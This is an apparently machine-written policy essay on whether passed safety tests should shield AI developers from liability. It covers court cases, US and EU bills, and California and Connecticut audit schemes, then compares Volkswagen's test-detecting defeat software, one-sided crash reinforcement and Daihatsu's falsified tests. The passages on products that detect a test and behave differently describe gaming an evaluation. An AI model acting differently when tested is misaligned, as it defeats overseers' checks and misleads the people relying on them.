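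The Supreme Court upheld the award six to three. No statute expressly displaced state lawsuits over prescription drugs, and FDA rules let the company strengthen its warning without waiting for permission. Justice John Paul Stevens noted that the agency had to monitor over 11,000 drugs with limited resources, while manufacturers knew far more about their own products, especially after people began using them. The maker therefore "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times." Two years later, the Court protected makers of generic drugs from similar claims because federal law requires them to copy the brand-name label.

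AI developers are in much the same position as Wyeth. They can retrain a model, tighten its safeguards or withdraw it without asking permission, and they see how millions of people use it after release. Even if a federal institute tested a model and found nothing alarming, the developer would still be the one to learn about new failures.

Congress could change this. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September 2026 that would give AI developers a duty of care, let the government block some releases, and override state AI laws. If officials had to approve a model and the developer could not alter it without their agreement, a pass would begin to resemble the FDA's review of the catheter in *Riegel*. If officials could block models but rarely did, the grounds for preemption would be much weaker. A clause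 preserving ordinary lawsuits would help plaintiffs, but Geier lost even though the car safety statute contained one.

### Proposals for AI in the United States

The White House has embraced liability, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented to Congress as an alternative to new regulation. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." This works only if injured people can win in court, and they may not be able to when an AI agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who called Illinois SB 3444 indefensible, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law."

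In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues for giving developers less protection than the usual rule does, because negligence law is too narrow. A court looks for a particular precaution that the developer should have taken, but for the most dangerous systems nobody may know a precaution that works. The careful choice might have been not to build the model yet, and courts rarely examine such decisions. Weil would have courts treat training and releasing these systems as abnormally dangerous activities, like blasting with explosives. The developer would then pay for the harm however careful it had been. A passed evaluation would be no defence, though a developer that tested well would presumably have fewer accidents to pay for.

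Weil also proposes a way to hold developers liable for risking disasters too large for any company to pay for. When a smaller accident reveals that a developer was running such a risk, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the disaster that didn't happen. The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, a podcast interview, calls this Weil's most provocative idea. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected cost of $1 million, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $10 million accident by the same kind of failure. To make the developer bear the full expected cost of the disaster, a court would have to add $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident.

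A court would have trouble estimating either probability, and good evaluations could directly change what a developer owes here. An award this large also raises a constitutional problem, because the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, and $1 billion would be a hundred times. Most states also require something like malice or recklessness before a jury can award punitive damages. Weil's plan would need new legislation, and perhaps the Supreme Court would have to change its position.

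Others think it is too early to rely on tort law at all. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school who had defended a federal moratorium on state AI rules. Frazier argued that the industry's norms were still forming and that differing state liability rules would hurt small developers most. Unsettled norms make negligence hard to judge, because the jury has to decide what a careful developer would have done. They matter less under strict liability, which doesn't require the jury to decide that.

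The *AI LEAD Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025 by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would write the Restatement's rule into federal law almost word for word. An AI system that violated a safety statute or regulation would count as defective with respect to the risks that law addressed. A court could consider compliance but could still find a defect. The same would go for warnings. The bill's provisions on developers' liability draw partly on a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of state legislators and businesses, according to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

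Few regulations set safety requirements for AI models yet, so the compliance clause would rarely apply. A developer would more often use its evaluations to show that it had taken reasonable care. The bill also includes a strict liability claim against developers who sell an unreasonably dangerous system, even if they "exercised all possible care". The compliance clause doesn't cover that claim, so judges would have to decide how much weight to give a pass in those cases.

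The bill also defines a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer couldn't escape a design claim by arguing that its tests had missed an ability. But someone suing over a design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. For an AI model, that might mean showing that different training or stronger safeguards would have worked, which is hard from outside the company.

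Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts went further in a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, released on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Under that standard, a developer couldn't avoid liability by citing a passed evaluation as proof of care, though it could still cite one to dispute whether its model caused the harm.

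The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, covers testing most fully. Under the bill, complying with regulations, voluntary standards or industry practice "does not by itself defeat liability". The court would consider whether the testers were independent enough, whether they had enough time and access to the model, and whether anybody had checked the controls in realistic conditions. A developer that found problems through a thorough evaluation could therefore fare better in court than one that passed an easy evaluation.

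Product liability would still leave gaps. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, lists open-source release and models that a company uses only internally among the limits of product liability. A model that does damage before its release may never have been a product on the market. A second piece of model legislation from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would cover catastrophes without requiring proof of negligence or a defect.

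### The European directive

The European Union has adopted a version of the evidence-only rule. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI, counts as a product, and liability is strict. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the relevant safety requirements when they judge this, along with how people can be expected to use the product and whether it keeps learning after sale.

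Under the directive, as in the Restatement, breaking safety rules hurts a maker's case more than following them helps it. If a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes a defect. The directive contains no presumption that a compliant product is safe. Compliance shields a maker from liability only when the legal requirement itself caused the defect, for example by requiring a dangerous part.

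AI developers may get more help from another defence, which protects a maker if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer would naturally offer its evaluations as proof, but these show only what that developer discovered, and the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered. If outside researchers had already published a way of finding the flaw, the developer's clean result would not establish the defence. EU countries may exclude this defence in some circumstances.

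The directive also addresses developers' control of the evidence. Once an injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose the evidence it holds, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the person has shown that a defect is likely. Only individuals can claim compensation, which covers injuries (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data. A business that loses money because of a faulty AI agent would have to rely on other law.

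### Lawsuits over AI testing

No court appears to have ruled yet on how much an AI developer's evaluations should count as evidence. As of December, no court had decided liability in the American chatbot cases, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), a blog by lawyers for manufacturers. The most important early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the product liability claim go ahead, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard about the company's testing.

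*Raine v. OpenAI* raises the subject more directly. Adam Raine, who was 16, killed himself in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. His parents allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model to a week so that it could launch the model before a Google product. OpenAI denies responsibility. It had published an assessment that rated GPT-4o medium risk, low enough for release under its own rules. The rating covered cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, persuasion, and the model's ability to act autonomously. Under the approach in section 4(b), passing a test counts only towards the risks the test was meant to reduce, so this rating should carry little weight in a case about a suicidal teenager. OpenAI would need to rely on its separate tests of how the model responded to talk of self-harm, and it has acknowledged that its safeguards for such talk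 can become less reliable in long conversations.

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries, though the ruling didn't depend on testing. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that Google argued users could check the answers themselves. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own.

### Whether the rule punishes companies for testing

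The main objection to letting juries weigh test results is that companies will test less. Viscusi's mock jurors typically imposed a larger penalty on a carmaker that had analysed a risk than on one that had ignored it, and Ford's crash tests were the most damaging evidence in *Grimshaw*.

But Ford lost because it sold the car after the car failed Ford's own tests. If Ford had made the improvements, the tests would have helped its defence. Lawyers who advise companies seem to agree that test records are worth having. In *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), an alert on the AI LEAD Act, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg tells developers to document their testing because the records "may be critical in defending against negligence claims."

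Whether testing pays depends mostly on what happens to developers who don't test. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a model has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that a flawed model has a 20% chance of causing $500 million of harm. A test that reliably finds the flaw costs $2 million, and fixing it costs $5 million. If the developer always has to pay for the harm, skipping the test costs it $10 million on average (0.1 × 0.2 × $500 million). Testing, and fixing any flaw found, costs $2.5 million on average ($2 million + 0.1 × $5 million), so the developer should test even though a pass gives it no legal protection.

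If victims can prove their case only one time in five without the developer's records, skipping the test costs $2 million on average, which is less than testing. The objection is correct in this situation, but the problem is that a developer that doesn't test can so easily escape liability. A legislature could address that by raising the expected cost of skipping the test. Under the model bill from the Future of Life Institute, developers would have to keep their evaluation records for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. If that raised the victims' chance of winning to three in five, skipping the test would cost $6 million, and testing would be cheaper again. The AI LEAD Act would do something similar for warnings by holding developers responsible for risks they reasonably should have foreseen as well as those they knew about.

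A developer may find a danger, add safeguards, document the remaining risk and release the model because it thinks the benefits are worth it. This will be common in AI, where testing can't eliminate the risk. Viscusi's experiment suggests that a jury that sees the document after a disaster may punish the developer for its honesty. Legislators could address this by limiting punitive damages for developers that investigated in good faith, without reducing victims' compensation. The trial judge in the Pinto case did something close to this when he cut punitive damages from $125 million to $3.5 million and left Grimshaw's $2.5 million in compensation unchanged.

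## The case for limited protection with conditions

Supporters of a middle position would give developers that pass safety tests more protection than a reduction in punitive damages for investigating in good faith, but less than the immunity in Ball's framework or Illinois SB 3444. They worry that developers won't volunteer for outside audits that earn them nothing, and that a developer nobody can sue will stop looking for problems once it has its certificate. They would therefore let a pass count in a developer's favor in court, let victims challenge it, and withdraw the protection from developers that mislead or ignore their auditors.

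### Regulatory markets and the IVO model

The idea of licensing private regulators for AI comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023), they argue that legislatures know too little about AI to write good technical rules, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. They propose that the government decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private firms to achieve them. Developers would have to buy regulatory services from one of these firms, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods under government oversight.

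This scheme doesn't need a liability shield, because developers have to join. Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes a voluntary version in which a state approves independent verification organisations (IVOs) and developers decide whether to have their models verified. Developers need a reason to join a voluntary scheme, and Fathom's first bill in California offered them protection from lawsuits.

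Fathom compares verification to crash-test ratings for cars. In the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), it also cites accounting standards, federal cybersecurity frameworks and the LEED ratings for green buildings. Most of these comparisons support independent ratings but not a liability shield. Carmakers want five-star ratings because buyers look for them, but people can still sue over a defective fuel tank in a five-star car.

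Some state cybersecurity laws already give companies legal credit for following somebody else's standard, which is what supporters of the middle position want for AI. Since 2018, a business sued in Ohio over a data breach has had a defence to tort claims if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. A similar 2021 Connecticut law only bars punitive damages. But the cybersecurity frameworks had been in use for years before legislators attached protection to them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent".

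The same committee describes a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that is closer to Hadfield and Clark's original proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft in June 2026. It would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year, so it wouldn't need to offer them an incentive.

### How California SB 813 lost its shield

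State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 went from a near-total shield to no shield in eighteen months. Fathom sponsored the bill, which in California means it was the outside group that proposed it.

The version of 26 March 2025 required the attorney general to designate private certifiers, known at the time as multistakeholder regulatory organisations. A defendant had a complete defence if one of these organisations had certified the AI product and the certificate was in force when the product injured someone or damaged property. The only exception was intentional misconduct. The defence covered both the developer and businesses that used the product.

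In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), California Senate Judiciary Committee staff called this protection immunity and gave the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software for its fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer, although the certifier might lose its designation.

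The committee's staff also thought the shield would discourage companies from investigating their certified products. A company that found a danger would create evidence that any later harm was intentional, so it would be safer not to look. Supporters of protection say ordinary liability also discourages investigation, but a shield doesn't remove that problem if a company can lose the shield by discovering a danger.

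Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the defence was unnecessary. It said that a developer could already tell the jury it had met a certifier's standards if they were good, and that injured people shouldn't lose their claims because of poor ones.

More surprisingly, business groups also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted the state to rely on established standards organisations. These groups represent many companies besides frontier developers, but their opposition suggests that the industry would not accept just any conditions in exchange for a liability shield.

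McNerney agreed to weaken the bill, and the committee approved it on 29 April by ten votes to none. Under the version of 1 May, certification would create a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The bill no longer protected businesses using the product. The appropriations committee warned that the presumption might encourage more lawsuits and make them more complex, at about $10,500 in staff costs for each day in court. A rule that favours defendants seems unlikely to encourage people to sue, although arguments over the presumption could lengthen a trial. The appropriations committee held the bill on 23 May, and it went no further that year.

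McNerney revived the bill in January 2026 without the presumption. A new state commission would designate IVOs to certify products, but the bill did not specify what effect a certificate would have in court. TechNet now complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7.

The Assembly's privacy committee added the final rule on evidence in July, as one of several amendments made in response to comments from interested groups. By then Consumer Attorneys of California was no longer on the list of opponents. Later amendments dropped the commission and gave its remaining work to an existing state agency. The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on 30 August, and the governor approved it on 9 September (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). He also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing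 framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or an audit in a lawsuit | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | Any defendant |
| May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The developer |
| January 2026 | None stated | Nobody |
| September 2026 (law) | Relevant but not conclusive | Either side |

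The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), kept no liability protection. It makes an audit performed to a standard identified under the act "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. This is close to the ordinary American rule that passing a test is only evidence. The act also says that failing to meet one of these standards does not by itself make a company liable. Nobody has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), and the state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate these organizations.

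The clause leaves much for judges to decide. It makes the performance of an audit relevant, whatever the auditor found, so a plaintiff could presumably use a critical audit against the developer. It doesn't require the auditor to be an IVO. It's also unclear which standards count, because the agency's main task is to write criteria for choosing auditors, and it only has to "identify and consider" existing standards when it does so. The act defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so a clean report may be weak evidence about whether a particular model gives dangerous advice.

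The clause could help developers most in strict liability cases, where a defendant's care is not supposed to matter. In 2018, the California Supreme Court held that evidence of industry custom may be admissible in a design defect case, depending on what the parties use it to prove. That case concerned a Toyota pickup sold without electronic stability control as standard. An AI developer with an audit can now cite a statute under which the audit is relevant.

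### Could an injured person have overcome the presumption?

The presumption in the May 2025 version of SB 813 was weaker than the word suggests. California law has two kinds of rebuttable presumption. One disappears once the opposing party produces enough evidence to support a contrary finding, and the other requires that party to prove the presumed fact false. Under the bill, a plaintiff could overcome the presumption by introducing "admissible evidence the court finds contrary" to it, which sounds like the first kind.

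Either kind of presumption would have changed little in a negligence case, where the plaintiff has to prove carelessness anyway, and neither would have been a defense to a strict liability claim. As in the heater case, the presumption could still have discouraged lawyers if judges had demanded stronger evidence than the wording seems to require.

A patient might ask a certified chatbot whether she can combine two medicines, follow its advice and damage her liver. She would have no access to the model's inner workings or the company's test results, but she would probably have a record of the conversation. That record would prove what the chatbot told her, but not that the developer was careless, since even a carefully tested model will sometimes be wrong.

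The chatbot's answers vary, so her expert can ask the public version the same question many times. If it gives the dangerous answer 3% of the time, the expert has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.97^100). The expert could then testify that any sensible test of medication advice would have caught the problem, which should be enough to overcome the presumption.

If the dangerous answer comes up only once in 10,000 times, 100 attempts have about a 1% chance of finding it, and 1,000 attempts have less than a 10% chance. The expert would probably find nothing, and the developer could say that its own tests found nothing either. Yet if people asked the chatbot ten million such questions a year, it would give about 1,000 dangerous answers. The developer might be able to find them in its conversation records, but the patient could not.

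Testing the chatbot from outside also works only while the version that injured her is still available. Developers often update models and retire old ones, so she may be testing a version without the flaw. She would then have to rely on other users' complaints, published research or warnings the company had received, much as Diana Levine could cite earlier amputations in her case against Wyeth. California's published risk summaries cover only catastrophic risks, so they wouldn't help her much.

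A presumption, unlike an immunity, usually lets a plaintiff demand the company's documents, provided her lawyer can afford to fight over trade secrets and review them. The most useful document might show that the developer had hidden a failed test from its certifier. The 2025 versions of SB 813 required certifiers to keep documents related to their work for ten years. The enacted law requires an IVO to keep only the information it removes from its annual reports, for five years. When legislators removed the developer's protection, they also removed a record-keeping requirement that would have helped plaintiffs challenge a pass.

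A presumption is easiest to overcome when a model fails often and in public. For rare failures, the outcome depends on records that the developer or its certifier holds. If a statute went further and made a patient prove that the certification itself was faulty, she would need those records in almost every case.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut attaches more conditions to the use of a pass than California does, but a pass in Connecticut is still only evidence. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the state's consumer protection department would approve up to five IVOs for a pilot programme. Each applicant must name the risks it will check, propose an acceptable level for each and explain how it will measure them. The Senate added the pilot in the same amendment that removed a "safe harbor program" from the bill, according to the Connecticut Office of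 Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026).

A developer can show a jury its model's IVO verification only if a private person is suing over an injury or property damage and the state approved the IVO to check for that kind of harm. If an IVO had verified the chatbot against misuse for cyberattacks, for instance, the developer could not use that result against the patient with liver damage. American courts would probably give such a certificate little weight anyway, but the act stops the jury from seeing it. Verification can cover harms to data privacy, but a developer can't use the result in a suit over a privacy breach that caused no injury or property damage.

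The rule is stricter in cases the state brings. A developer can't use verification as evidence when the attorney general or a state agency takes action against it, and verification creates no "presumption, inference or defense in any such action". The quoted words apply only to state enforcement, not to private lawsuits, because they follow directly from the part of the sentence about state enforcement, and the legislature's research office reads them that way. The act doesn't create a presumption in private suits either, but leaves the jury to decide how much weight to give the verification. The rule for state cases also protects against a de facto safe harbour, because a developer can't answer an enforcement action by producing its certificate.

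Developers can lose even this limited benefit. According to the research office, a developer can't use the evidence if it acted wilfully, wantonly or recklessly, materially misled the IVO, or failed to make a correction the IVO required. These conditions make sense, but the one on recklessness is awkward to apply. The two sides often dispute whether the developer was reckless, and a judge would have to form a view on that before deciding whether the jury could hear about the verification.

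The state can also suspend or remove an IVO if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was checking for and the harm reveals a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. The March 2025 version of SB 813 made any significant harm from a certified product grounds for removing the certifier. The narrower rule is fairer because even a good verifier will occasionally approve something that hurts somebody.

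Before the pilot began, legislators replaced it with a new version in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) describes a programme with the same rules on evidence that runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. The department has to evaluate the programme by the end of 2028, fifteen months after it starts. By then the department may know how many developers have joined, but a lawsuit over a verified model is unlikely to have reached a jury.

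### Protection in return for disclosure

A company can also earn protection by reporting its failures, without having to pass a test. The best-studied example is the audit policy that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000. A company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days, can avoid the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. If the company found the violation without a systematic audit but meets the other conditions, the EPA reduces that part by 75%.

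The EPA limits this protection in several ways. It can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law. Violations don't qualify if they are repeated, caused serious actual harm, or were found through monitoring that the law already required. The policy also doesn't prevent private lawsuits. A factory that reports a leak may avoid a fine, but neighbours who fell ill can still sue for compensation.

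Many states went further in the 1990s. Oregon passed the first audit privilege law in 1993, and more than twenty states adopted a privilege, immunity from penalties, or both. A privilege keeps a company's audit report out of court, often in private lawsuits as well as those brought by the state. The EPA opposed these laws because they made it easier for companies to hide evidence of pollution. For an injured person, a privilege can be worse than a reduced fine because it may stop her from using the document she needs to prove her case.

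Research on these policies gives the middle position some support. *Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations when regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and also when they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), by the same researchers, found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these companies less. The reduced scrutiny seems to have been deserved on average, though companies that volunteer information may already be better run than others.

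*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, was less favorable to the EPA's policy. It compared the violations that companies reported under the policy with those the agency found itself. The reported violations were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork than pollution. A company might report a missing form but not a leaking tank, so a regulator can't judge such a policy by counting reports.

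Aviation offers similar protection to pilots who report incidents. A pilot who breaks a federal flying rule by mistake and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. Crimes, deliberate violations and accidents don't qualify. The programme collects reports of near misses that investigators might otherwise never hear about, and since nobody has been hurt, it doesn't take away any victim's claim.

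An AI developer could get similar credit for reporting a near miss, such as an agent that nearly deleted a hospital's records. Rewarding the incident reports that California already requires would make less sense. The larger problem is that California's fines are so small that a company with billions in revenue would gain little by avoiding one. Protection from private lawsuits would be a much stronger incentive, but it would make it harder for injured people to get compensation. A legislature could limit that harm by keeping a voluntary report out of evidence while letting plaintiffs obtain the underlying test results and conversation records in the usual way.

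## Emissions and crash tests: whether a pass showed safety on the road

How much a passed test should shield a manufacturer from liability and blame depends partly on whether products that pass are safe in ordinary use. Cars offer the best record for checking this, because regulators have measured exhaust in laboratories since the early 1970s and test bodies have crashed thousands of cars into barriers. Researchers can compare those results with what happened on the road.

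### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

A carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA before it can sell a model in the United States. The carmaker tests the cars and submits the results, and the agency repeats some of the tests at its own laboratory. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) describes the procedure. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a set schedule of speeds, and bags collect the exhaust. The main schedule imitates city driving and lasts 1,874 seconds, about half an hour. The agency can compare results because every car follows the same schedule, but the schedule is published, so carmakers know every acceleration and stop in advance.

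In 2006, Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market, where the limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help to form smog, was about to tighten. The company later admitted, in a statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice, that supervisors had realised they could not meet the limit with an engine that enough Americans would buy. Engineers adapted software from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, to recognise the published test schedules. When the software detected a test, the car ran its emissions controls properly. Otherwise it cut them back, and sometimes emitted 35 times as much NOx as the limit allowed. Some engineers objected, but at a meeting in November 2006 a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

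Customers benefited in some ways from Audi's cheating. The company's larger diesel engines cleaned their exhaust by injecting a urea solution from a tank. Injecting less of it on the road allowed Audi to fit a smaller tank, which left more boot space and let owners drive further between services.

In 2012, parts began to fail in Volkswagen customers' cars. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put more strain on the exhaust system than it could take. They changed the software so that the car started in road mode and switched only when it recognised a test. To make the switch more reliable, they had the software check whether the steering wheel was turning, since a car being tested on rollers drives straight. Volkswagen installed the change in cars already on the road during routine maintenance and told regulators and customers that it was an improvement.

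### How road tests exposed the gap

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, paid West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars in ordinary driving. All three had passed the American tests. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the researchers fitted portable equipment to the cars and drove them through Californian cities, along motorways and up a mountain road. California's air regulator also tested two of the cars on rollers. The NOx limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

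| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A, a Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B, a Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C, a BMW X5 | Not part of the laboratory tests | At or below the limit, except for about 10 times on hilly rural roads |

The researchers identified the cars only by letter, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that the two worst were Volkswagens. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have made the cars cleaner than in the laboratory, where the test includes a cold start. Over nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the Passat averaged six times the limit, although it met the limit while cruising on flat stretches. The researchers warned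 against generalising from three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating.

California's regulator and the EPA asked Volkswagen to explain. For more than 18 months, the company blamed driving patterns and technical faults and offered fixes that left the software hidden. In March 2015, California approved another year's sales of Audi's larger diesels after Audi employees falsely said those cars did not have the same problem. The regulators then threatened to refuse certificates for Volkswagen's 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, an employee ignored supervisors' instructions and told California officials that some cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers. Volkswagen formally admitted using a defeat device two weeks later, while some of its staff were destroying documents. The EPA publicly accused the company on 18 September, according to the agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

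Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. Earlier settlements were worth $14.7 billion for the smaller engines and $1 billion for the larger ones. Together, the penalties and settlements total $20 billion, or about $34,000 for each car sold in the United States.

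### Cheating, illegal design and lawful design

American law bans devices that weaken emissions controls in normal driving, known as defeat devices, with a few exceptions, such as to prevent damage to the vehicle. Carmakers must disclose any feature that adjusts the controls. The EPA Office of Inspector General points out that a defeat device can be illegal without being fraudulent, because engineers may design it badly or misunderstand how the parts interact. Volkswagen committed fraud because its staff knew that the cars broke the emissions limit and lied about it.

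European courts have disagreed about which designs are lawful. After the scandal, Volkswagen updated the software in its European cars. The new version fully recirculated exhaust gas, which reduces NOx, only when the outside temperature was between 15°C and 33°C. Germany's vehicle authority approved the update, but in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this was also a defeat device, since Europeans often drive in colder weather.

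An English judge read the law more narrowly in July 2026, in test cases against Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) quotes Judge Sara Cockerill as saying that the ban covered only devices with an "intentional and/or impermissible purpose" of changing the controls when they detect the test. She rejected most of the main allegations. The litigation involves about 1.6 million people, and the claimants' lawyers are considering an appeal. A further trial on the consequences of any breaches was due to start in October. If her reading stands, a carmaker whose diesels pollute heavily on cold days can rely on having passed the test, as long as the software wasn't responding to the test itself.

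Carmakers could legally lower their official fuel consumption figures without secret software. The old European test accelerated cars slowly, taking 26 seconds to reach 50 kilometres per hour. Carmakers could start it with a fully charged battery and declare a figure up to 4% below the one they measured. The test also determined the car's official carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, which depend on how much fuel it burns.

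ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2019) compared official figures with records from about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. New cars emitted about 8% more CO2 on the road than in the test in 2001, and 39% more in 2017. Over the same years, the average official figure fell 30%, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising*. Adjusted for the gap, average emissions fell only 10%, from about 184 to 165 grams, so most of the official improvement did not occur on the road.

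Traffic and air conditioning also raise fuel use, so the gap does not show that carmakers designed every car to exploit the test. But ordinary driving has always involved traffic, and drivers can't have changed their habits enough to explain a fivefold increase. Drivers spent more on fuel than the official figures had led them to expect, and governments that taxed cars by their official emissions lost revenue. Because the cars had complied with the rules, drivers had no obvious wrong to sue over.

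### Crash tests on the other side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, introduced a new crash test in 2012. A car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a rigid barrier with only the driver's-side quarter of its front. The barrier misses most of the structure that normally absorbs a frontal impact, as can happen when a car clips a tree. Many cars did badly at first. By 2016, according to the institute, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 models, and about three-quarters of those then earned the top rating, "good".

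The institute then took seven small SUVs that it had rated good and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating there. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's structure pushed 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door came open. Some cars had visible reinforcement on only one side, but others that looked symmetrical also protected the passenger less well.

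This was lawful and made some sense, because every moving car has a driver while the passenger seat is often empty. The institute had also encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. But a buyer who saw a good rating for frontal protection had no reason to think it applied to only one of the front seats. The rating was accurate for the driver-side crash the institute had tested, but it was little guide to how well the car would protect a passenger in the same crash on the other side.

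### Daihatsu's falsified tests

Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, cheated more crudely than Volkswagen. In April 2023, after a whistleblower's tip, the company admitted that it had altered the door linings of cars used in a side-impact test to make the linings less likely to break into sharp edges. The cars it sold did not have the change. The admission covered about 88,000 cars, most sold abroad under the Toyota name. A month later, Daihatsu found that it had tested only one side of two hybrid models against a pole and submitted those results for both sides.

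In December 2023, an independent committee appointed by Daihatsu reported 174 further irregularities across 25 kinds of test. They affected 64 models, including discontinued ones and cars sold by Toyota, Mazda and Subaru. The earliest dated from 1989, and they became more common after 2014. In some crash tests, staff had set off the airbags with a timer because the sensor that should have triggered them was not ready. Other staff had entered false figures for headrest impacts and test speeds. The committee blamed very tight development schedules, which left staff feeling that a car had to pass at the first attempt. Few managers outside the testing department understood its work well enough to notice the irregularities.

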